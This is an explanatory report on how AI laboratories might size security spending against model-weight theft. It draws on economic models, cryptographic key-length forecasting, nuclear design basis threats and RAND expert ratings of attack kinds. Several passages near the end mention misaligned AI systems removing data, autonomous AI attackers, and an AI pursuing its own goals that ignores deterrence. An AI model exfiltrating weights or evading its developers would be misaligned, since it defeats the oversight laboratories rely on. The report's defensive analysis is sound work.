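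Researchers have extended the Gordon-Loeb model. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), for instance, covers attacks that arrive in bursts. But modeling the timing of attacks more realistically doesn't help much if the owner doesn't know how capable the attackers are.

### Waiting to see what attackers exploit

*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) models a defender protecting an asset against a number of possible attacks, each of which a specific defense would stop. The attacker knows what every attack costs and uses the cheapest one still available, but only if it is profitable. The defender has only a rough idea of these costs, so the weakest link may not be where the defender expects, and this uncertainty is central to the model.

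Böhme and Moore compared a defender who must choose all the defenses at the start with one who can add more after each round. In their main example, the asset is worth $1 million, a successful attack costs the defender $25,000, and there are 25 possible attacks. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000 and each of the others to cost $1,000 more than the last. In the table, σ measures how far the true costs of attacks differ from what the defender expects.

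| Uncertainty (σ) | Defenses, if chosen once | Rounds with an attack | Initial defenses, if more can follow | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

In Böhme and Moore's model, a defender who must choose all defenses at once buys an extra one to be safe if slightly uncertain, but gives up if very uncertain, because the money would probably go to the wrong places. A defender who can respond later starts with fewer defenses, lets some attacks succeed, and fixes the weaknesses they reveal. When uncertainty is at σ = 1, this defender suffers more attacks, but the return on security spending rises from 31% to 53%. Böhme and Moore concluded that a successful attack is not necessarily a sign of bad management.

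Their real-world example is payment cards in the UK. After banks began requiring PINs in shops, fraud there fell as expected, but criminals moved to foreign cash machines and to purchases without a physical card much faster than the banks had foreseen. Many banks then began giving customers devices that check PINs for online payments.

A bank can learn this way because each fraud is small. In the main example, one attack costs 2.5% of the asset's value and the game continues. But by the time a theft of model weights reveals the weakest link, the thief has the model, and fixing the link protects only later models. A stolen algorithmic insight may be worse, because the thief can apply it to later models too.

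Lead time is the other difficulty. Böhme and Moore's defender repairs a weak link before the next round, but a laboratory might need years to build a missing defense, and attackers could exploit the same weakness throughout. The model does partly account for large upfront costs. When Böhme and Moore added unrecoverable costs, moderately uncertain defenders bought more protection at the start.

Waiting still makes sense where the laboratory can learn from attacks that do little harm. An intruder who gets through an outer layer and then sets off an alarm reveals a weakness while the weights are still safe. Attacks on other companies can be just as informative. Waiting therefore suits minor intrusions and outer defenses much better than the last barrier around the weights.

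Cheaper attacks would also change the starting point. If the attacker gains what the defender loses, the eleven defenses at σ = 0 are those against attacks costing $25,000 or less. If AI made every attack $10,000 cheaper, 21 of the 25 attacks would be profitable.

### Keeping the option to invest later

In 2003, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued for a "wait-and-see" approach by treating security spending as a real option. A real option is the opportunity, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. It has value because the firm may learn in the meantime that the investment would waste money.

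Suppose a laboratory is considering a facility that costs $100 million. There is an even chance that very capable attackers will appear, in which case the facility would prevent $300 million of expected losses. Otherwise it would prevent only $20 million. Building now would save $160 million on average, for a net gain of $60 million. If the laboratory could instead wait a year, find out which attackers it faces, and build only if it needs to, it would gain $200 million half the time and nothing the other half. That averages $100 million, which is $40 million more than the gain from building now.

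That calculation leaves out the risk of a theft during the delay, which later information could not undo. If a theft would cost $1 billion, a 4% chance of one in the extra year without protection cancels the whole advantage of waiting.

A long lead time makes waiting riskier. Suppose the facility takes three years to build. A laboratory that starts now goes without its protection for three years, and one that waits a year goes without it for four. Waiting adds exposure in the fourth year from now, so the laboratory should compare the 4% with attackers' abilities in that year. If attackers are improving quickly, a laboratory that judges by today's threat will greatly underestimate the risk of waiting.

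The same reasoning favors spending a little early to shorten the lead time. A laboratory could pay for designs and a site now and put off the main construction. It would keep most of the value of waiting and be exposed for less time if the news were bad.

A laboratory could act faster by suspending the systems at risk until it has installed a fix. Suspension costs money every day, but it takes only hours and can be reversed later. It could be a useful stopgap when permanent protection is years away, provided that someone notices the danger before the theft.

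### Choosing without a forecast

The option calculation requires a probability for each kind of attacker, and the even chance in the example was invented. Robust decision methods are for problems where nobody can justify such a probability. Analysts list many possible futures, test each plan in all of them, and look for a plan with acceptable results across the range. Researchers at RAND developed a well-known version for long-term policy questions such as water supply.

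A common measure is regret, which is how much more a plan costs in a given future than the best plan for that future. The table applies it to the earlier example, with *v* at 80% and three possible values of α. Each cost is the spending plus the remaining expected loss, in millions of dollars.

| Spending | Cost if α = 10⁻⁷ | Cost if α = 10⁻⁸ | Cost if α = 10⁻⁹ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
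| 0 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 631 |
| 79 | 169 | 526 | 820 | 60 |
| 105 | 175 | 495 | 829 | 30 |
| 183 | 224 | 466 | 859 | 59 |

Spending $105 million is not ideal against any of the three attackers, but it is never more than about $30 million worse than the ideal amount for that attacker. The laboratory can work this out without estimating how likely each attacker is.

A laboratory that spent the low-regret amount of $105 million would still have a 72% chance of a breach against the strongest attacker. Its regret is low only because no other amount would have done much better. To keep the probability of a breach to at most 10%, the laboratory would need to spend $70 million against the weakest of the three attackers, $700 million against the next and $7 billion against the strongest. Having to spend $7 billion to protect a $1 billion asset is a strong reason to look for a different defense. These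 methods may be most useful for finding the futures in which every plan on the list fails.

The answer also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they leave out the strongest attacker, the spending level with the lowest regret rises to about $125 million, because the money is not mostly wasted in any of the remaining futures. Analysts who never thought of such an attacker would arrive at this higher figure without knowing they had left anything out.

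Robust methods handle irreversible losses and long lead times better than waiting does, because analysts can include both in the futures they test, such as one in which a capable attacker arrives before the facility is ready. This only helps if the analysts give the loss a realistic size. If they set it at $1 billion, they are treating a ruined laboratory like any other cost.

### When attackers and defenders both invest more

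AI may strengthen defenders as well as attackers, since both can use it to look for flaws. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models what happens when both sides invest more in ground invasions and in cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both cases, more investment favors the attacker when total investment is low and the defender once it is high enough. The paper calls this pattern "offensive-then-defensive" scaling, or OD-scaling.

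A simplified calculation shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, each side finds any given flaw with probability *p*, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds a flaw that the defender missed. The probability of this is *p*(1 − *p*) for each flaw, so the attacker's overall chance of success is 1 − [1 − *p*(1 − *p*)]^10.

If both sides search so little that *p* is 1%, the attacker succeeds about 9% of the time. At 50% each, the attacker finds five flaws on average and the defender has missed half of them, so the chance of success is 94%. At 99% each, it falls back to about 9% because the defender has fixed almost every flaw. Searching harder would then barely help the attacker, who would succeed less than 10% of the time even after finding every flaw.

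Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest in the abstract of *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that their analysis may help explain the effects of AI applications that mainly scale up existing capabilities, which corresponds to an attacker launching more attacks of existing kinds. The argument gives defenders some reason for long-run optimism, but they can infer little from it about an attacker who invents a new kind of attack, since neither side would have been searching for it.

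The effort needed to reach the safe region is also unclear. With a thousand flaws instead of ten, a defender who finds 99% still misses about ten, and an equally thorough attacker is almost certain to find at least one of them. A large, frequently changing system would need a nearly complete search, repeated after every update. The calculation also assumes that defenders fix flaws immediately. Both points favor making the critical parts of a system small. Defenders can bring a component with few flaws into the safe region with much less effort, and a formally verified component may have none of the flaws that its proof covers.

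Defenders may face a dangerous period before they benefit. A laboratory whose *p* rises from 1% to 50% has a much better security program but is far more likely to be breached, because attackers have improved too. It could avoid much of this period by searching its own software with the best tools before attackers have them. If the laboratory reached 99% while attackers were still at 50%, the attackers would have about a 5% chance of success.

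### Losses that fall on other people

In all these models, the defender weighs its own spending against its own losses. When a breach also hurts other people, firms usually spend less than would be best for society, because they pay for all of the protection but receive only part of the benefit. Like a polluter, a company that connects an insecure computer to the internet bears only some of the damage when criminals use that computer to attack others.

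A stolen frontier model could cause a lot of damage of this kind. The laboratory would lose sales and its lead over competitors, but the victims of any attacks using the stolen model might have no connection to it.

Suppose, again for illustration, that the theft in the earlier example would cost the laboratory $1 billion and everyone else $9 billion. With *v* at 80% and α at 10⁻⁷, the best amount for the laboratory to spend in its own interest is still $79 million, but the best amount for society is $273 million. The gap is much wider against the strongest attacker, for whom α is 10⁻⁹. The laboratory would then rationally spend nothing, while the best amount for society would be $1.8 billion, which would cut the probability of a breach from 80% to 28%.

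*Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* describes an extension of the Gordon-Loeb model that puts an upper limit on this gap. Counting other people's losses raises the best amount to spend by at most 37% of their expected losses, which would be about $2.7 billion in the example. The extension uses the same kind of reasoning as the original rule, so there is no reason to think it would hold any better in the counterexamples.

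Firms also affect one another's security. Lelarge modeled a large network in which an infection can spread from one member to the next. A member that protects itself makes the others safer, so each is tempted to rely on the rest, and the network always ends up with too little protection. A member's incentive to invest can fall as more of the others invest, or it can rise, in which case the members may get stuck at a low level of investment because nobody wants to go first. Laboratories that share suppliers, cloud providers or software could face either problem.

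Böhme and Moore pointed out that uncertainty alone can make low spending rational, even for a firm that bears every loss itself. Low spending caused by uncertainty needs a different remedy from low spending caused by losses that fall on others. Making laboratories liable for damage to others would give them a reason to count it, but would not help them predict which defenses will fail. Better information about attackers would help with that, but a well-informed laboratory could still disregard most of the damage because it falls on others.

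## How cryptography, nuclear plants and the military planned for stronger attackers

Economic models of security take the attacker's strength as given, so someone has to estimate it separately. Cryptographers, nuclear regulators and military planners have made such estimates for decades. Cryptographers faced attackers whose computing power grew at a fairly steady rate. Nuclear regulators had little evidence to go on because terrorists rarely attacked plants. Military planners faced foreign states that they did not expect to keep out.

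### The cipher that a small nonprofit broke

In 1977, the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM had designed and the National Security Agency (NSA) had modified. Its keys are 56 bits long, so there are 2^56, or about 72 quadrillion, possible keys. No published attack was much faster than trying them all, so the security of DES depended on how many keys an attacker could test.

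Researchers almost immediately estimated the cost of breaking DES. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul recount a 1977 proposal for a $20 million machine that would find a key in 12 hours, later corrected to $50 million and two days. In 1993, Michael Wiener published a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would take three and a half hours. US officials still maintained that governments could not read DES messages, or that a multimillion-dollar network of computers would need months to read one.

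In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties nonprofit, announced that it had built such a machine in under a year for less than $250,000. The machine tested 88 billion keys per second and won a public code-breaking contest in 56 hours. Trying every key would have taken about nine and a half days, but EFF was a little lucky and found the right one after a quarter of them. Six months later, EFF and a worldwide team tested 240 billion keys per second and won the next contest in less than 23 hours (EFF, 1999).

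The attackers had used a known technique with more computing power, and cryptographers had expected such an attack for 20 years. Companies kept using DES anyway. According to EFF, 466 American and 281 foreign encryption products included it in late 1997, and the cryptographer Matt Blaze complained that people were still designing new systems around it.

Secret work was probably well ahead of the public record too. Lenstra and Verheul report that after Wiener presented the 1993 design at a conference, someone offered him a similar machine, already five years old, at 85% of the cost. They therefore refused to treat a system as safe merely because nobody had published a way to break it. AI laboratories should be just as wary of assuming they are secure because no thefts are publicly known.

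### Choosing a key length for a future year

Lenstra and Verheul's 2001 paper replaced guesswork about key lengths with a formula that anyone could check. They assumed that DES had been good enough for commercial use until 1982, when its first five-year review was due. They then worked out how long a key must be for an attack in a later year to be as unaffordable as an attack on DES was in 1982. Two trends matter:

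- The computing power that a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. One extra bit doubles the number of keys and so cancels one doubling, which means the key must grow by 12/18 of a bit per year.
- Attackers' budgets double every ten years, which adds another 1/10 of a bit per year.

Together these come to 23/30 of a bit per year, so a key that must stay secure until year *y* needs 56 + 23(*y* − 1982)/30 bits. For 2026, that is 56 + 23 × 44/30, or 89.7, which rounds up to 90.

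| Year | Key length | Computing an attacker cannot afford (1982 = 1) | Minimum cost of a machine that finds the key in a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 56 bits | 1 | $40 million |
| 2002 | 72 bits | 41,000 | $159 million |
| 2026 | 90 bits | 14 billion | $841 million |
| 2050 | 109 bits | 4.9 quadrillion | $4.4 billion |

A 90-bit key is meant to protect ordinary commercial secrets. A machine one-hundredth the size of the one in the 2026 row would take 100 days to break such a key and would cost about $8.4 million, which is within the budget of an OC4 operation on RAND's scale.

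Official recommendations are higher than the key lengths given by Lenstra and Verheul's formula. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists a minimum of 112 bits from NIST up to 2030, 128 from the French and German agencies, and 256 from the NSA. The formula does not reach 112 bits until about 2055 or 128 until about 2076. This margin is large enough to absorb serious forecasting errors. If computing power per dollar had doubled every nine months since 1982 instead of every 18, the formula would give 119 bits for 2026, still less than 128.

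The margin also adds far less work for the user than for an attacker. The AES cipher runs ten rounds with a 128-bit key and 14 with a 256-bit key, so the longer key takes the user about 40% more work. An attacker trying every key has to do 2^128 times as much.

Nobody knows how to buy a margin like this for a whole organization, because no purchase doubles the work of every attacker against a laboratory's staff, buildings, suppliers and software at once. Each extra bit in a key halves an attacker's chances. In the earlier worked example with the Gordon-Loeb model, the first halving of the breach probability cost $10 million, the second would cost another $20 million and the third another $40 million.

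A long cryptographic key protects only against attacks on the key itself. Lenstra and Verheul wrote that nearly all the failures they had seen came from badly designed protocols or weak passwords. In one example, many networks accepted 14-character passwords but encrypted each half separately, so users got little more protection than a seven-character password would have given.

New techniques are harder to forecast than computing power. For RSA, a widely used system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, Lenstra and Verheul assumed that attack methods would become twice as effective every 18 months, roughly as they had over the previous 25 years. This gave a key length of 2,236 bits for 2026. Researchers disagreed about whether to expect any progress in attacks on elliptic curve systems, so Lenstra and Verheul gave two key lengths for 2026, 170 bits without progress and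 205 with it.

This works only if progress is gradual. Lenstra and Verheul warned that "a single bright idea" could make a system useless, as happened to one popular family of cryptosystems in the 1980s. They also left out large quantum computers, which would break both RSA and elliptic curve systems.

AI laboratories can copy the method more easily than the formula. A laboratory could choose a date on which it considered its defenses adequate, estimate how quickly the amount of hacking an attacker can buy for a dollar is growing, and publish both figures for others to dispute. But it would have trouble finding a unit for hacking, because an hour of it may achieve nothing or may find a flaw that gives access to the whole network, whereas each key tested adds the same amount of progress to a search.

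### Mosca's inequality

A sudden break requires a different calculation, because no gradual lengthening of keys will keep up with it. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organizations must replace vulnerable encryption before anyone builds a large quantum computer, and sooner still if they have secrets that must last. Mosca's rule for how much sooner uses three numbers:

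- *x* is how many years the information must stay secret.
- *y* is how many years it will take to migrate to new encryption.
- *z* is how many years it will be until someone can break the old encryption.

If *x* + *y* > *z*, the organization is already late.

Suppose a laboratory wants its training methods to stay secret for five years, needs four years to migrate to new encryption, and expects attackers to break its current encryption in seven. Five plus four is nine, which is two years too long. An attacker can record the laboratory's encrypted messages as they are sent and read them in year seven. Messages from the first two years will no longer matter by then, but those from the third and fourth years will, so the laboratory would have to finish migrating in two years to protect them. If migration took more than seven years, the old encryption would fail before its replacement was ready.

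Nobody knows *z*. In 2015, Mosca put the chance that someone would break a common form of RSA at one in seven by 2026 and one in two by 2031. An owner who plans for 2031 therefore accepts a 50% chance of being late, which is far too high for a valuable secret. *z* also depends on advances in mathematics, as well as on quantum computers. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5 came from AI-assisted mathematics, and more findings like these could shorten *z* for some systems.

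According to the Global Risk Institute's *A quantum of prevention for our cyber-security*, cryptography differs from other defenses because it takes so long to replace. A company can remove a corrupt insider or fix a software bug once it discovers the problem, but it has no quick fix if its cryptography fails. Some parts of AI infrastructure are also slow to replace, including buildings, specialized chips and the basic layout of a network.

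For a new building, *y* is the lead time, but *x* often does not apply. A thief cannot record a locked room today and open it in seven years, so the laboratory is late only if the stronger attacker arrives before the building is ready. The exception is an attacker who can prepare in advance. An intruder may already be in the network when the laboratory moves its systems to the new building, or may have copied encrypted weights to decrypt later.

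### Deadlines for quantum-resistant encryption

Governments have begun to set deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant cryptography. In June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which covers the US government's most valuable and sensitive systems (Federal Register, 2026). Agencies must use quantum-resistant methods to agree on encryption keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. The previous target was 2035 (Kim, 2026).

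Mosca's inequality helps to explain why keys come before signatures. An adversary can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them later, a risk that the order mentions, while forging signatures is mostly a danger once the attacker has a quantum computer. The 2030 date may still be too late for some secrets. If an agency uses the old encryption just before the deadline to send a document that must stay secret for ten years, that encryption has to remain unbroken until the end of 2040.

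The order also calls for a rule requiring certain federal contractors, possibly including some AI laboratories, to comply by the end of 2030. Other private owners of critical infrastructure will get help with their plans but no deadline. The dates do not apply to national security systems, though the NSA's director must report every year on those systems' progress.

Agencies first have to find out which encryption they use. *GSA says post-quantum work on PIV cards shows new encryption can work* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the General Services Administration has begun running quantum-resistant encryption on employees' identity cards, which suggests that the new methods can run on old technology. But officials were still discussing how to adapt older systems and fill gaps in their knowledge of which encryption the government uses. *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*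 (Coker, 2026) describes NIST's October guidance, which helps agencies start with their most sensitive systems.

An AI laboratory could do the same and begin with the data that must stay secret longest. That may be its algorithmic insights rather than its weights, because better models will eventually make the weights less valuable.

### The attacker that nuclear plants must be ready for

With no trend like the falling price of computing to extrapolate, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat, which describes the attackers that every commercial nuclear plant must be able to stop from releasing radiation. The details are secret, but they cover the attackers' number, training, weapons and tactics, the size of any vehicle bomb, and how much help they have from an insider.

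*Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains how the NRC arrived at these figures. NRC analysts reviewed intelligence on terrorism around the world and reported to the commissioners twice a year. They looked mainly at what terrorists had already done, including how often, where, and against what sort of target. They left out infiltration by air, for example, because terrorists had seldom used it against fixed sites.

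The NRC wrote the first design basis threat in the late 1970s and had revised it twice by the time of the audit. It added vehicle bombs after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In April 2003, in response to the September 11 attacks, it assumed more attackers, a wider range of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Congress then ordered a public rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service (2006) listed further proposed additions, such as attacks by boat and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault.

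Both revisions came after attacks. Plants then had until October 2004, three years after September 11, to make the required improvements. The industry estimated its spending since the attacks at over $1.2 billion, or about $18 million per site. A three-year cycle may be fast enough to keep up with armed groups, whose weapons change slowly, but AI changes much faster. AI laboratories have one advantage over the NRC because they can measure a new model's hacking ability before any attacker has used it.

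The NRC's analysts considered a larger attacking force but rejected it, partly because the authorities would be more likely to detect a larger group before it struck. Human attackers face this limit in most fields, since every recruit might talk or make a mistake. One person can run a thousand copies of an AI agent without recruiting anyone, though the target might still detect the agents' activity on its network.

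### Pressure to assume a weaker attacker

In January 2003, the NRC sent a draft description of the new threat to the industry, other agencies and state governments. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry, objected to several parts of it. Some sites had too little land to put barriers far enough from the reactor to protect it from the proposed vehicle bomb. Defending against one of the weapons would cost up to $7 million per site, plus up to $2 million per year.

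The analysts reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped several weapons. The commissioners later removed two more, although the analysts had good evidence for both. Investigators had found one in weapons caches in the United States, and the other appeared in captured terrorist training videos.

NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further analysis of intelligence and of which defenses were reasonable. GAO did not show otherwise, but it found that the NRC appeared to have relied on "what the industry considered reasonable and feasible to defend against" instead of on the threat. The same analysts assessed the threat and collected the industry's objections. The commissioners also had no written criteria for what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to handle.

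GAO recommended that the NRC give the two jobs to different people, and according to GAO's follow-up, the NRC did so. GAO also recommended written criteria, which NRC officials had resisted because such criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion.

AI companies are even more exposed to this problem, because the same company often assesses the threat and pays for the defense. A company can reasonably decide that defending against some attackers costs too much. But if the people who estimate the attackers' strength also take account of the budget, nobody else can tell how much risk the company has decided to accept. A laboratory could keep two documents, one on what attackers can probably do and another on which attackers it will defend against.

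The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons facilities, assumed attackers would have more weapons than the NRC assumed. It set the strictest requirements for sites that store nuclear weapons or the material for them, because a theft there could do far more damage. The NRC also noted that a thief has to get past a site's security twice, on the way in and on the way out, while a saboteur who is willing to die only has to get in. Similarly, a laboratory's limits on outgoing data may stop an intruder from taking the weights, but do nothing to stop the intruder from altering them.

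### Mock attacks

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests nuclear plants with "force-on-force" inspections, in which a professional team plays the attackers and tries to reach equipment whose loss would release radiation. After 2001, the NRC began holding these inspections every three years instead of every eight and introduced laser equipment to simulate weapons. An inspection typically includes three exercises over three days.

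The mock attackers may use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, so passing shows that a plant can cope with the assumed attacker but not how it would do against a stronger one. According to POWER's *security force* coverage, plants and fuel facilities failed to protect their target equipment effectively in one of 23 exercises in 2014. This result is good evidence about the guards but almost none about whether the NRC assumed the right attacker.

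Shortly before the audit, the commission approved a voluntary option for plants that clearly succeed in the first two exercises. In a further exercise, the attackers can go beyond the design basis threat. AI laboratories would learn more from tests like this, in which the attackers get stronger until the defense fails. They would also need to keep the test plans secret. In one inspection GAO observed, a leak about the planned scenario may have helped the guards.

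Such tests may be hard to keep up when no attack has occurred. According to *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), a statement by the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, the NRC revealed in April that it would phase out the inspections it leads. The NRC has separately reported that it was instructed to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks."

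Plants must also give "high assurance" that they are protecting their computer systems against cyberattacks. In June, the agency's inspector general issued nine recommendations to make inspections of these protections more effective, consistent and efficient (NRC OIG, 2026).

### Leaving enemy states to the government

The NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967) exempts nuclear plant owners from designing protection against attacks by an enemy of the country, "whether a foreign government or other person". NRC officials told GAO that the rule was written with a Cuban attack on a Florida plant in mind.

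The boundary became less clear after 2001. The NRC did not use the rule to exempt plants from defending against groups like al Qaeda, but it left defense against some attacks, such as those from the air, mainly to the federal government. The industry argued that certain weapons were typical of an enemy of the United States, so plants should not have to defend against them. One commissioner gave the same reason for removing two weapons from the list.

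This division of labor makes sense if the government can do its part. It has an air force, can watch the coast, and can threaten to retaliate against Cuba. An AI laboratory is in a worse position, because foreign intelligence services are among the most likely thieves of its weights, and they can attack over the internet without having to get past the military. Exempting laboratories from defending against states would leave a large gap in their security unless a government agency took over some of the work, for example by monitoring networks or vetting staff. The exemption would also be hard to apply during an attack, since the defenders may not know whether the intruder is a state, a criminal group or an AI system.

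### Military systems that cannot all be defended

Armed forces have to defend against enemy states themselves. In its 2013 report *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat*, the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Department of Defense, divided attackers, including enemy states, into six tiers, mostly by how they obtain the flaws they exploit.

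| Tiers | Source of flaws | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| I and II | Already known | People who use others' tools (I) or develop their own (II) |
| III and IV | Discovered by the attacker | Skilled attackers who find unknown flaws (III) and organized, well-funded criminal or state teams (IV) |
| V and VI | Created by the attacker, for example by influencing a product's design or manufacture | States that can spend billions of dollars over years (V) and can combine hacking with all their military and intelligence powers (VI) |

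The board's tiers are in one way easier to apply to AI than RAND's scale. An amateur whose AI system discovers new flaws has clearly gained a middle-tier ability, whatever the system cost. The top tiers are harder to reach with software alone. AI might help an attacker plant a flaw in a supplier's code, but bribing an engineer at a chip factory still takes people and money.

The board concluded that the department could not be confident of defending its systems against the top tiers of attackers, and it did not recommend trying to do so everywhere. It recommended better ordinary defenses across the department against the low and middle tiers. To counter the strongest attackers, it proposed relying on deterrence and a small set of vital forces. The department would protect its nuclear forces first, then separate a limited part of its conventional forces from the rest and make that part resilient,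 so that it could keep operating during an attack or recover from one.

Separation is well suited to AI laboratories, because a laboratory that cannot afford top-level protection for every laptop might afford it for the few servers that hold its model weights. Deterrence would work poorly, since a company cannot threaten a foreign state with retaliation, and an AI system pursuing its own goals may not respond to threats.

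Resilience helps against sabotage but not theft. If an intruder alters a model, the laboratory can restore a clean copy, provided it notices the change and has kept that copy out of the intruder's reach. But it cannot make weights secret again once someone has copied them.

A laboratory also uses its most valuable systems all the time. An air force can keep some of its bombers off shared networks until a war begins, but an AI company makes money by running its best models for customers, and its researchers need those models for their own work. The company could still isolate its unreleased models and the insights behind them, and accept weaker protection for models already on sale. But isolating the unreleased models would slow the researchers developing them.

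## What experts judge attackers can do

A laboratory first needs to estimate what attackers can do if it wants to keep its view of them separate from its budget. Known attacks are a poor basis for this estimate because the most capable attackers are the least likely to be caught. The main public estimates come from expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting specialists' judgments. RAND has done this twice for AI laboratories, first for the theft of model weights and then for the theft of algorithmic insights.

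### Ratings for the theft of weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were six government security specialists, six from the security industry, four independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats.

RAND listed 38 kinds of attack in nine categories, ranging from running unauthorized code to physical entry and human intelligence (recruiting or manipulating people). It included an attack if it found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented thought the attack was new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

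Each kind of attack then received a score from 1 to 5 for each operational capacity. The score stands for the chance that a single operation succeeds against a single target. A 1 means up to 20%, a 5 means more than 80%, and the scores between them cover 20 points each. Four examples show how differently the scores can rise:

| Kind of attack | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
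| Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Deliberate backdoors in access-control products | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The experts first gave their own estimates. RAND then showed them tentative scores, asked for corrections, and held workshops where they could debate. Most commented on only a minority of the attacks. Some gave ranges or descriptions instead of numbers, so RAND could not calculate a true average and used what it called a conceptual "center of mass". It overruled anyone who called an attack infeasible for a group that had already carried it out. Scores that were too high were harder to overrule, because a lack of known cases is weak evidence that a group can't carry out an attack.

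RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only widely available protections, equivalent to SL1, and whatever defense the attack was aimed at. A laboratory at SL3 should therefore be harder to attack than the scores suggest. An attack counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the theft would take several more steps, so a score of 5 doesn't mean that the attacker would probably get the weights.

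Experts judged eight kinds of attack, including the last two in the table, infeasible up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. But "infeasible" here means a score of 1, which can mean an almost one in five chance of success. If an attack works 15% of the time and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds about 80% of the time. Repeated attempts on the same laboratory would help less, because the score also reflects whether the target has the weakness at all. Still, cheap AI labor makes it much more affordable to attack repeatedly and to attack many targets.

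RAND also used the cut-off to assign each defense to a security level, choosing the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for the attack it counters. If AI raised an amateur's chance of succeeding at an attack from 15% to 25%, the defense against that attack would belong at SL1, even if RAND had placed it at SL3 or SL4.

### Ratings for the theft of insights

In May 2025, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a two-day workshop in San Francisco for RAND's second study. Ten experts attended and ten more contributed in their own time. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Most of the 20 participants specialized in some branch of security, including three in human intelligence. The study lists only one participant with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety.

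The study covers 44 kinds of attack, 38 from the earlier framework and six new ones. Most of the new ones involve watching, overhearing or talking to people who know the secrets.

Participants judged which attackers could carry out each attack and how well each security level would counter it. The researchers compared the two judgments using a "gap score". Suppose an attack scored 4 for OC3 attackers but the SL3 defenses against it scored only 2. The gap would suggest that SL3 was too weak, and the researchers would consider strengthening it. They adjusted the final security levels using these comparisons and later comments from participants and people attending the Frontier Model Forum.

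Experts judged several kinds of attack feasible for every attacker, even OC1, including those involving exposed credentials, badly configured systems, former employees, deceived staff and compromised software suppliers. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, these attacks succeed mainly because of the defender's human and organizational failures, so the attacker needs little technical skill. AI could let more people find and exploit these weaknesses, but even without AI, a laboratory should fix them whichever attacker it expects.

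The participants were most worried about human intelligence, including what employees give away in casual conversations or conference talks. Compromising hardware suppliers was much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers, because it takes physical access, relationships with manufacturers or a long-term presence.

The study covers AI systems as attackers in less detail. The researchers' topic labels for the workshop discussions included attacks by autonomous agents and the removal of data by a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Neither is among the 44 kinds of attack in the final list. That list includes leaks through coding assistants and the poisoning of training data, but the study gives no rating at any level for theft initiated by an AI system.

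### Disagreement about the strongest attackers

Experts in the first study agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 attackers than about OC4 and OC5. They had fairly similar views on ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical entry, supply chains, human intelligence, and whether attackers have access to many zero-days. These are mostly attacks that academics seldom study or that only a few attackers can carry out.

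The experts disagreed even more about how to stop such attackers. Some told RAND that its SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others said that no system could significantly hinder an OC5 operation. If either group is right, a laboratory that goes beyond SL3 is wasting its money, at least as far as OC5 is concerned. The case for SL5 depends on the truth being somewhere between these two views, and RAND's compromise between them is not evidence that it is.

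Experts also hotly debated limits on outgoing data. Some considered the limits extremely useful and easy to combine with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive. A company that serves millions of customers may have to set the limit so high that it offers little protection.

In the second study, some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical security measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community thought them essential against states. Outsiders have no good way to tell whether the intelligence specialists know of attacks that the others have never seen or are simply used to working in buildings with these measures.

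For AI-specific attacks, by contrast, the experts in the first study mostly agreed that nobody knew how feasible they were. RAND marked the scores for these attacks as liable to change very rapidly. A single central score doesn't show whether experts share the same uncertainty or disagree. A 3 could mean that everyone thinks the chance is about even, or that half the experts think the attack is easy and half think it nearly impossible. The second case is more worrying for an owner choosing a security margin, because one of the two groups is badly wrong.

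### Reasons to expect underestimates

RAND thought its own assessments might be too low. Security experts have missed some methods of attack so far, and RAND expected attackers to invent new ones. It also warned against relying on detected operations to judge what attackers can do. Advanced intruders usually go unnoticed for years, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

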